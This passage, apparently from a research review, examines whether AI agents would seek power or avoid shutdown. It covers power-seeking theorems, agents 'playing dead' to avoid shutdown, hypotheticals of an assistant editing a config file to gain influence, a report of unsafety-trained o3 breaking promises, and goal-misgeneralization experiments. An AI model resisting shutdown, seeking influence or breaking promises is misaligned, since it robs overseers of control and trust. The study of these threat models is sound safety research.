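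Longer goals change this, because the agent has to choose what to do before it can see the results. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting without an internal representation, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues argue that this cannot work for an agent that generalizes to long tasks, but their proof rules it out only when the agent has to commit itself in advance, as it does by raising a flag. Like *E. coli* swimming towards food, the office assistant that varied its messages and repeated whatever brought replies could still find new tactics without a model, because it could make many attempts and lose little when one failed, but it would do badly at an opportunity that allowed only one attempt.

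### Random choices and hidden facts

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random. Without that assumption, an agent could toss a coin to decide which flag to raise. It would have a 50% chance of picking the branch that succeeds, whatever the traffic is like, which is always at least half the best possible success rate. Yet its choice of flag would contain no information about p. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an observer can still recover the probabilities from an agent that randomizes whenever δ is below one half, although less accurately than from an agent that never does. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

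Even so, a guarantee that fails as soon as an agent does very badly on one of the required goals applies to few real systems. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with a condition on average regret and also allows random choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether something will happen. Its regret on that bet, as a share of the best possible chance of success, is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

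where w is the probability that it makes the worse bet, and m is the distance of the event's true probability from one half. If the event has an 80% chance, m is 0.3, and an agent that bets the wrong way a fifth of the time has a regret of 0.15. If the event has a 51% chance, even an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only 0.04. Low average regret therefore forces an agent to tell apart only those cases where a mistake would cost it something.

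A constant policy, which always gives the same answer, can also do well on a test where nearly every bet has the same correct answer. Nayebi excludes such tests by requiring that each side be the clearly correct answer in a reasonable share of bets. Developers face the same problem when they try to infer something about a system's insides from its test scores, because they could learn very little from a high average on one-sided tests.

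Most real systems observe only part of their situation, a case Richens and colleagues left open. Nayebi addresses it with bets on what the agent will observe if it carries out a certain series of actions. A bet at even odds shows only whether the agent treats the event as more or less likely than one half, so an observer cannot tell a probability of 0.6 from 0.9. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. By varying that chance, the observer can find where the agent switches between the two. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated probability is at most 0.15.

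An agent that cannot see everything also has to remember. Suppose two conversations with the office assistant both end with the words "Thanks, that's all". One user has solved her problem and has an 80% chance of coming back tomorrow. The other has given up and has a 20% chance. If the assistant keeps only the last message, it must bet the same way on both users. However it bets, it makes the worse bet half the time on average, which gives a regret of 0.375. An assistant with lower regret on such pairs must retain something that distinguishes the two conversations. The theorem applies to memory of whatever affects the prediction, and it holds for any network architecture.

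Nayebi extends the argument to systems that work under changing regimes, where two histories that end in the same observation call for opposite bets because the regimes differ. A competent system must therefore keep a persistent record of the current regime. Nayebi compares these records to the basic functions of emotion, which influence behaviour across many tasks at once, but does not claim that the system feels anything. The records may be the closest thing to a motive that these theorems establish, though a system needs them because they carry information about its circumstances, and they need not represent any outcome it tries to bring about.

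### World models without goals

In all of these newer results, the system is given its goal. Richens and Everitt assume a known objective, while Nayebi supplies a goal with each decision, as do Richens and colleagues. The theorems describe what a system needs to serve whatever goal it receives, much like the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects training to produce. They don't cover what the system would do without a goal, or whether it would ever set one for itself.

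The theorems also don't show that a system uses its information to plan, and Richens and colleagues say so. A lookup table that lists the right action for every history and every goal would meet all the conditions of the theorem, and an observer could recover the whole environment from it by raising k and watching the flags. But the table never predicts anything or compares plans. It contains the probabilities only implicitly, as a railway timetable contains the speeds of the trains.

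Nobody could build that table, because the number of possible goals grows far too fast with depth. A real network would have to compress it, and one way to do so is to calculate each answer from a world model. That makes planning more likely, but this conclusion depends on the compression argument, and the selection theorems don't remove that argument's difficulties about running time and which solutions training can reach.

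The theorems also don't cover a system that dependably finds new ways to gain influence. Such a system would seek one kind of outcome, through actions that change the world, in conditions unlike those of its training. Richens and Everitt allow for new conditions but exclude actions that change the world. Richens and colleagues include such actions but keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. A system might therefore be able to exploit some new opportunities without a complete world model.

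A defender of the claim can use these theorems to show that a simple rule, like the one that adds up vans and warehouses, cannot be good at many different long tasks, because its choices don't contain enough information about consequences. A critic can point out that a world model works for any goal. Richens and colleagues suggest that competence at a set of simple tasks could, in principle, give a system enough knowledge to succeed at every other task in that environment. An assistant trained only on harmless requests might therefore already have the information it needs to gain influence in ways nobody rewarded. It would lack only a reason to use that information, which a badly worded request could provide.

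The critic's argument holds only if the simple tasks involve every transition that the observer wants to recover. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and the proof uses a separate series of goals for each one. If none of the assistant's tasks depended on what happens after someone edits the file that selects the company's AI model, the theorem would not imply that the assistant knows the result. The assistant might have worked it out from its knowledge of similar files, but that kind of generalization is the point in dispute. The theorem assumes competence and does not establish how far that competence will extend.

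### What would a theorem about goals have to assume?

Nayebi's argument about memory suggests one approach. Suppose the office assistant learns in the morning which of two departments to help and must act in the afternoon. If the best action depends on the department, an assistant whose memory is the same in both cases must sometimes choose badly, so a competent assistant has to keep some record of its instructions. If the instructions and the afternoon's decisions vary enough, a theorem of this kind could show that the assistant represents its task goal for as long as the task lasts.

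Selection theorems establish that a system must represent something only where a difference in that thing changes the best action. They therefore can't show that a system represents a goal that stayed the same throughout training. If training rewarded the same outcome every day, it could shape the whole policy around that outcome without creating any internal state that stands for it. If training had always rewarded gaining influence, the theorems would give no reason to expect an explicit representation of influence.

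A theorem about standing goals would thus need different assumptions. It might keep the outcome fixed, vary the means of reaching it very widely, and limit the system's memory or computation. It would have to prove that storing the outcome and working out the means takes less of the limited resource than any collection of rules. That would amount to proving the compression argument for goals. It would also have to exclude feedback rules such as keeping one hand on the maze wall, which work in varied surroundings with very little memory or computation.

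Coherence theorems draw conclusions about preferences directly. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot that polishes a floor, then judges the room cleaner without polish and removes it, over and over. A robot with consistent preferences would finish and move on to the next room. Coherence theorems generalize this example. Roughly, they say that if a strategy has no alternative that does at least as well in every case and better in some, then it is equivalent to maximizing the average value of some measure of success, called a utility function, under some set of probabilities. If selection can find the better strategies, it should remove the inconsistent ones.

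The word "equivalent" limits what we can conclude from these theorems. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth notes that coherence theorems connect the utility function to the real system only through its behaviour. That makes the utility function a goal description in Dennett's sense. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to give such a description, with beliefs and a utility function, even to a policy that acts completely at random.

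The theorems also rest on demanding assumptions. Wentworth (2021), in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, explains that they treat actions as bets, usually need some resource that works like money, and often assume that the agent has no internal state. He suggests that theorems about power-seeking might one day supply a substitute for money. DragonGod, in a later review of *Selection Theorems*, adds that the agent's preferences must stay the same over time, not depend on how it reached its present position, and rank every pair of options. Humans and financial markets don't fit this description well. Markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can reliably exploit, but they have internal state, and Wentworth thinks they are best described as a committee with several utility functions. So a system can have no exploitable inconsistency and still not behave as if it had a single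 goal.

One of these results, the Kelly criterion, is directly about selection. It applies to a trader who makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of her wealth on each. Traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth almost certainly have the highest long-run growth, so they come to own most of the market whether or not anybody aimed at that result. Suppose each bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. The best stake is a fifth of the trader's wealth, which gives an average growth of about 2% per bet. A program that only follows the rule "stake a fifth" increases its wealth exactly as fast as one that represents future wealth and calculates the stake. If wealth brings influence, selection will favour both programs equally.

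The two programs behave differently when the odds change. If the chance of winning falls to 55%, the program that always stakes a fifth of its money almost stops making gains. The other program, if it detects the change, cuts its stake to a tenth, and its money keeps growing by about 0.5% per bet. Until the odds changed, both programs were coherent, so no coherence theorem could have shown which of them had a goal.

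## Do theorems about power-seeking apply to systems without goals?

Unlike selection theorems, power-seeking theorems assume that a system pursues some unknown goal and describe what it will probably do. Many of them concern shutdown, because a system that is off can no longer influence anything.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state gives, they take the best score an agent could get from that state under each of many reward functions, then average those scores.

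Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and it maximizes its long-run average reward. It will shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward. If we assign four different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and the agent stays on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that the same tendency holds in many larger environments, because shutdown is one final state and staying on usually leaves several others within reach.

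"Most goals" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, but developers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, while trained policies are rarely optimal. Their theorems therefore don't establish what training will produce.

### Goals that fit the training

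Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to trained agents. They divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's behaviour in the visited states is the best possible for that goal. For example, if the coin in a video game was always at the end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible. Training-compatible goals can assign any rewards to the unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and that each is equally likely.

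The agent then arrives in a new state, from which it can't return to any state it knew in training. One action shuts it down, and it collects any reward for the shutdown state only once. Other actions lead to states that it can visit repeatedly. No reward is negative, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

Suppose the office assistant is on an unfamiliar computer system. It can shut down, or it can do one of three jobs (mail, calendar or files) forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a job that gives a reward of r at every step is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r, while shutting down gives its reward only once.

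| Goal | Off | Mail | Calendar | Files | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Shut down (100 against 40 for mail) |
| Off and mail swapped | 4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | Mail (1,000 against 4) |
| Off and calendar swapped | 1 | 4 | 100 | 0 | Calendar (1,000 against 1) |
| Off and files swapped | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 | Files (1,000 against 0) |

The swaps change rewards only in states the assistant never visited in training, so if the original goal is training-compatible, all four goals are.

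The general proof works the same way. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be higher than any job's, because the agent can collect a job's reward repeatedly and shutdown is still better. Swapping shutdown's reward with a job's means the agent can collect the higher reward many times by doing that job, so shutdown is no longer best. Each swap produces a different goal, so every goal under which shutdown is best comes with n others under which it isn't, where n is the number of states the agent can revisit often enough. Shutdown is therefore not the best choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is three quarters in this example. The true share can be higher. If the original goal gave mail a reward of 20, mail would be worth 200, and staying on would be best even under that goal.

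"Often enough" depends on γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the assistant first reaches a job on its third step. All its visits to that job then count for only 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or half a visit, so swapping the rewards may not change the best choice. The result therefore applies to agents that give substantial weight to rewards in the fairly distant future.

### The step that fails for habits

Now suppose the assistant has only habits. In training, it learned to press the highlighted button whenever a dialogue box appeared. On the unfamiliar system, a box appears with the question "Shut down now?" and two buttons.

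The proof requires each swap to change what the agent does in the new state. But this assistant never received any reward from the unfamiliar system, so changing those rewards would not have changed its training or its habits. It presses the highlighted button under all four goals in the table, so it either always shuts down or always stays on, depending on which button the box's designer highlighted.

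The proof doesn't require the assistant to represent a goal anywhere. It requires only behaviour that is optimal for some training-compatible goal, and shutting down is optimal for the first goal in the table. But the theorem then depends entirely on the assumption that all such goals are equally likely. There is no reason to expect a collection of habits to behave as if it had a goal chosen at random.

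Critics have a similar objection even for agents that seem to pursue something. Most goals compatible with an agent's training would send it to arbitrary places in a new maze, whereas real agents tend to keep seeking things that went along with reward in training. Defenders answer that the theorem is meant to predict only that the agent will stay switched on, not where it will go, because staying on helps it reach most of the places it might want to go. Staying on would usually also help an agent act on motivations left over from training.

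That answer is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it. Once training makes some goals more likely than others, the fraction n/(n + 1) no longer gives the probability of avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list two of their assumptions, that the system learns a goal and that this goal is drawn at random, among those they hope future work will relax.

### Rules that do not optimize

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any rule that takes in a setting θ, such as a list of utilities, and produces a choice. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes it favour A, we can rearrange the setting so that it favours B. If n different rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same setting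 twice, then among all the rearrangements of any setting

(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

For example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Rule | Death more likely | Equal odds | Survival more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
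| Choose the lowest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random among utilities of 3 or more | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always choose the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the rule that always chooses the ghost fails the condition. Even a rule that ignores the utilities and chooses at random tends to survive, because two of the three options lead to survival. This is probably the existing theorem closest to goal-free influence-seeking, since it doesn't require the system to want anything.

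The random rule is more capable than it looks, though, because it picks a final outcome at random and then does whatever brings that outcome about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. To reach an arbitrary destination, a driver needs either a plan, which implies a task goal, or a suitable habit for every junction on the way.

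Rules that vary over actions can have the opposite tendency. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. If every move except down were fatal, a rule that is retargetable across moves would tend to choose one of the four fatal ones. A rule that is retargetable across final outcomes would tend to choose down, because nearly all the outcomes can be reached only by going down. Because habits select actions rather than outcomes, the theorem gives no general reason to expect them to favour survival.

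For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli apply the condition to the training process instead of the finished policy. The policy could consist entirely of habits, as long as different rewards would have produced different habits. Selection worked this way in the simulated arithmetic market, where changing the payment rule changed the behaviour.

However, training can be retargeted only towards outcomes that it reaches. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never found its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward placed outside that room could affect what it learned. Suppose a better algorithm explores a few more rooms and trains an agent that stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword in a later room. Swapping the two rewards would then produce an agent that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally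 be more retargetable, and suggest that Go-Explore, which can explore the whole level, already is.

A novel opportunity is like a room that DQN never entered. The rewards beyond it played no part in training, so changing them could not have changed the system's habits. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that highly capable agents may have internal goals, and that different training rewards would produce different goals. Such agents would satisfy the condition, but only because they have goals.

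Habits could also satisfy the theorem's condition if changing the rewards in familiar situations also changed what the system does in unfamiliar ones. An assistant rewarded for keeping its users might edit the file that drops a rival, while one rewarded for brevity might leave the file alone. The theorem would then apply if rearranging the familiar rewards dependably moved the system towards outcomes with more influence. That depends on how habits generalize, which is outside the theorem's scope. Developers could test this by training many copies of a system on rearranged rewards and comparing what they do in the same unfamiliar setting.

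### Does accepting shutdown carry over?

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether a system that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. It represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters.

Their first result concerns policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Then in a similar enough environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible score reaches one within N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the same actions give similar rewards and lead to similar states.

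The result has an exception, which Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. They replace the shutdown state with a near copy, in which one action brings a tiny reward and a tiny chance of returning to normal operation. By their measure the environment has hardly changed, but nearly optimal policies never shut down and instead hibernate for a long time before coming back. The theorem therefore requires a clear gap between real shutdown and every other state. Gunter and colleagues note that digital organisms in computer evolution experiments played dead in a similar way, so foresight may not be necessary for this behaviour.

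The second result doesn't assume a reward function or a goal. It treats a language model as a fixed policy that turns a numerical representation of its input into probabilities for the next token. A small change in the representation can change these probabilities only by a limited amount. So if the model very probably shuts down in the settings where developers tested it, that probability can fall only by a limited amount in settings with similar enough representations. This holds regardless of why the model shuts down.

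Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that this may guarantee little. The permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice, and a system that eventually shuts down might resist and do harm first.

The argument doesn't simply work in reverse, because an arbitrarily small change can turn an agent that never shuts down into one that always eventually does. If every action gains a one-in-a-million chance of causing shutdown, the agent will shut down within a million steps on average. But this reversal can take a very long time, and over a fixed number of steps, small changes have limited effects in both directions. If the probabilities at each step shift by at most a tenth of a percentage point, the probability of any result over 50 steps can shift by at most five points. Over a fixed number of steps, then, a habit of gaining influence should survive small changes about as well as a habit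 of accepting shutdown.

The bound no longer restricts the model's behaviour when a new opportunity comes with input very different from anything in training. If the input looks familiar and only the consequences are new, the model will act much as before. Gunter and colleagues allow for the second case by including, in each state, side information that the language model can't see. For example, a model that came across the decisive settings file could gain a great deal of influence by editing it, but would edit it only about as often as it edits similar files.

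### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results fall far short of showing that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents willing to disempower humanity permanently, but power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and an agent can pursue some power without being willing to go that far. Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown doesn't show that it would disempower humanity, since it might want to stay on to save whales, for example.

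Thorstad mainly criticizes the theorem by Turner and colleagues, and his sharpest example concerns the way it counts outcomes. In the example, developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in the assistant's case, each as easy to reach and stay in as the three jobs, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements. By the same counting argument, the assistant will probably go and count sheep. Developers would then have an easy way to prevent power-seeking, if the prediction is right. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all nine states as much the same as being off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

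He also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of this objection because they rearrange only the rewards that training left open. Still, what a system learned in training may make some of those arrangements much more likely than others.

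Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. He suggests that language models understand morality too well to misread their goals disastrously, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. What a model says in conversation is weak evidence about what it will do when it has something to gain. For example, the versions of o3 without safety training often broke their promises.

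Thorstad's argument also concerns only power that agents pursue, so it is no reason to worry less about the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a more qualified defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He compares positions by which outcomes an agent could bring about from each, and with what probabilities, rather than by counting states. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and go further in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected utility will prefer the first position, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

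Real choices are seldom so clear, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. If a good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one 0, an agent that wants only to avoid one outcome expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants.

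The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximize expected utility would find it tempting, unless they were already content or the attempt had serious downsides. In a world with many powerful actors, the chance to gain such power might never arise. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

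A real chance at near-absolute power would be unlike anything in training. If Tarsney's argument is right, many systems with goals would be drawn to it, because it would help with almost any goal. A system made only of habits would respond to familiar cues in the situation, so the amount of power available would matter only if it changed those cues.

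## How do trained game-playing agents act in situations they never met?

Researchers who train an agent on a video game control every level it plays, whereas nobody can list everything in a language model's training data. After training, the researchers can change one feature of the game and see which parts of the agent's behaviour stay the same.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few of them. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers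 put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

Similarly, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When researchers then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the rewards gave it no reason to prefer either.

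Langosco and colleagues made the right-hand wall in CoinRun permeable to test whether the agent's goal had become reaching the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. If it had wanted to be at the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The wall was therefore not its goal, even though assuming so had predicted its behaviour very well until then.

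The algorithm trains a policy, called the actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. Training had produced something more like a wall goal in the critic. Its estimate was highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor walked on. Inferring the agent's aim from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

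The habit "move right, and get past whatever is in the way" explains the CoinRun results better than a goal does. It accounts for the agent's behavior in every test, including the one with the permeable wall, and doesn't require the agent to represent any outcome. The maze results are less clear. The way to the top right corner of a maze often leads down or left first, so an agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends. An agent that reliably reaches the corner must have some way of working out a route, or enough habits to get the same result. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

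They also applied the agent-or-device calculation of Orseau and colleagues in a small grid world. The calculation scores a policy as an agent and as a device, and the lower score determines its class. A policy that went to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it was classed as an agent. A policy that had memorized one path and got lost from a new starting point scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it was classed as a device. The calculation therefore separates competent failures from incompetent ones.

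In later experiments, a little variety in the coin's position during training changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent went for coins anywhere, including in places where it had never seen one. An agent called ACE, described in *CoinRun* (2023), trained with the coin always at the right and then continued learning on levels where the coin had moved. It learned to seek the coin even though it received no information about rewards on the new levels.

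These agents may still have been following a habit, since an agent that goes towards anything that looks like a coin would pass all these tests. With the extra variety, the coin was no longer always at the end of the level, so training no longer rewarded going to the coin and going to the end equally.

### Too many keys

Barnett, who proposed the lunar lander example, also suggested a maze containing keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted score. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the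 keys it already had.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training could produce this. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake as well as chests may pick up keys a little too early, but it still has an incentive to go on and open chests. Training on these mazes therefore hardly distinguishes it from an agent that cares only about chests. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, however, it makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

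This experiment comes closest to influence-seeking. A key gives the agent no reward, but it lets the agent do more later. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good policy, and the agent kept doing so when extra keys had become worthless. The delivery firm's rule of adding up vans and warehouses would fail in the same way if the city had no more parcels to deliver.

The agent tried to reach the displayed images of keys it already held, which suggests a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key. An agent that collected keys to open chests would have had no reason to do this. So a habit of gathering resources can carry over to a setting with a different balance of resources. But the keys were familiar, and the maze contained no new way to open a chest.

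### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner may make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a type of network known since 2019 to play Sokoban very well. The network processes each view of the board several times before moving, but its designers gave it no model of the game or planning procedure, and it learned only from rewards.

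The researchers used simple probes of the network's activity to look for plans. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The predictions were far more accurate when the probes used the network's activity than when they used the board alone. Together, these predictions form a map of arrows that usually connects the boxes to the targets. The map became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

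A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans directly. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent took the short route. For each direction, and for "never", the trained probe supplies a list of numbers w, which the researchers added to the network's activity g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a run as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

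| Change to the last layer | Success with the trained probe's numbers | Success with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the CoinRun experiments provide. The network stores an intended route, and changing that route changes what the agent does many moves later. A network that only linked the current view to the next action would have no stored route to change.

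Bush and colleagues also tested the agent in situations that never came up in training. They added extra boxes and targets, and made walls appear mid-level. In some levels a wall vanished partway through, opening a better route, and the agent changed its plan to use it. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so we can't infer from them how often the agent would succeed. The agent did literally take an opening that had not existed a moment before, but it did so by pushing a box across an empty floor, which it had done millions of times.

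In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of network on 10-by-10 boards. They could read over 90% of its box moves 50 steps before they happened. They then replaced its output stage so that the network could handle boards of any size. On levels from other collections, it solved 221 of the 486 that were within the training limits and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. In long zigzag corridors, it solved boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much computing time it had.

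A follow-up study of the network's internals helps to explain that limit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that parts of the network's memory, called path channels, each represent pushing a box or moving in one direction. When given a level, the network marks the squares next to the boxes and targets. It then extends each marked path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

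Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels at a single step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. So the network's planning method worked on much bigger boards than it had trained on, but its signals had been too weak to maintain a long path.

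Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. In 2024 they had found, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later discovery of competing paths supports the newer conclusion, at least if a crude comparison of plans is enough for a network to count as a mesa-optimizer.

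The agent has a task goal, because it represents where the targets are and chooses pushes that lead there. But it doesn't represent everything training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes scored higher, but the path channels don't encode a route's length. The agent normally takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The step penalty never changed in training, and the selection theorems don't require a network to represent something that stays constant.

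The same agent also seems to habitually gain time. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for each step. In the 2024 experiments, the agent's plans were less accurate when it began a circle than at comparable moments in other games (51% against 68% on a standard measure of accuracy), and they improved faster while it walked. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained a new version that could stand still for a smaller penalty, that version replaced many of the circles with standing still.

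Thinking time is useful in any hard level, much as money is useful for many goals, but there is no evidence that the network represents time as something it needs. Training could simply have strengthened pacing whenever the plan was incomplete. An incomplete plan is a cue inside the network that can occur in any level, so the pacing habit can appear in many more levels than a habit tied to a particular arrangement of boxes. This counts against the premise that goal-free behaviour depends on cues that a novel opportunity will lack.

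### When a habit overrules the plan

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network processes a position once before proposing a move, yet it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, but the training did not specify how it should arrive at a move.

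Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller one did not. They altered each position slightly so that the best move was different, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied its activity for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on the square where the player would move on the following turn, and it did. Changing that square's activity in one layer reduced the network's preference for the right move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

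A single connection carried much of this information from the later move back to the first. Removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues used unusually hard puzzles, which makes look-ahead more likely, and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this depends heavily on the position.

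Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

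Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding it. When they shifted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran the original training procedure on these positions, which probably never came up in training, and it put an average of 93% of the weight on the winning move. Training would therefore have rewarded the sacrifice if these positions had come up, but the network had learned caution from the positions it did see.

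This closely parallels the rats that kept pressing the lever even though they knew the reward had lost its value. It also complicates the claim about novel opportunities, because a system may plan well enough to find an opening and still not take it, out of a habit formed in ordinary situations. That is somewhat reassuring, but the restraint is not secure. A modest change to the network's activity removed most of it, and Leela's normal search also finds the winning moves if it has enough time.

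### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

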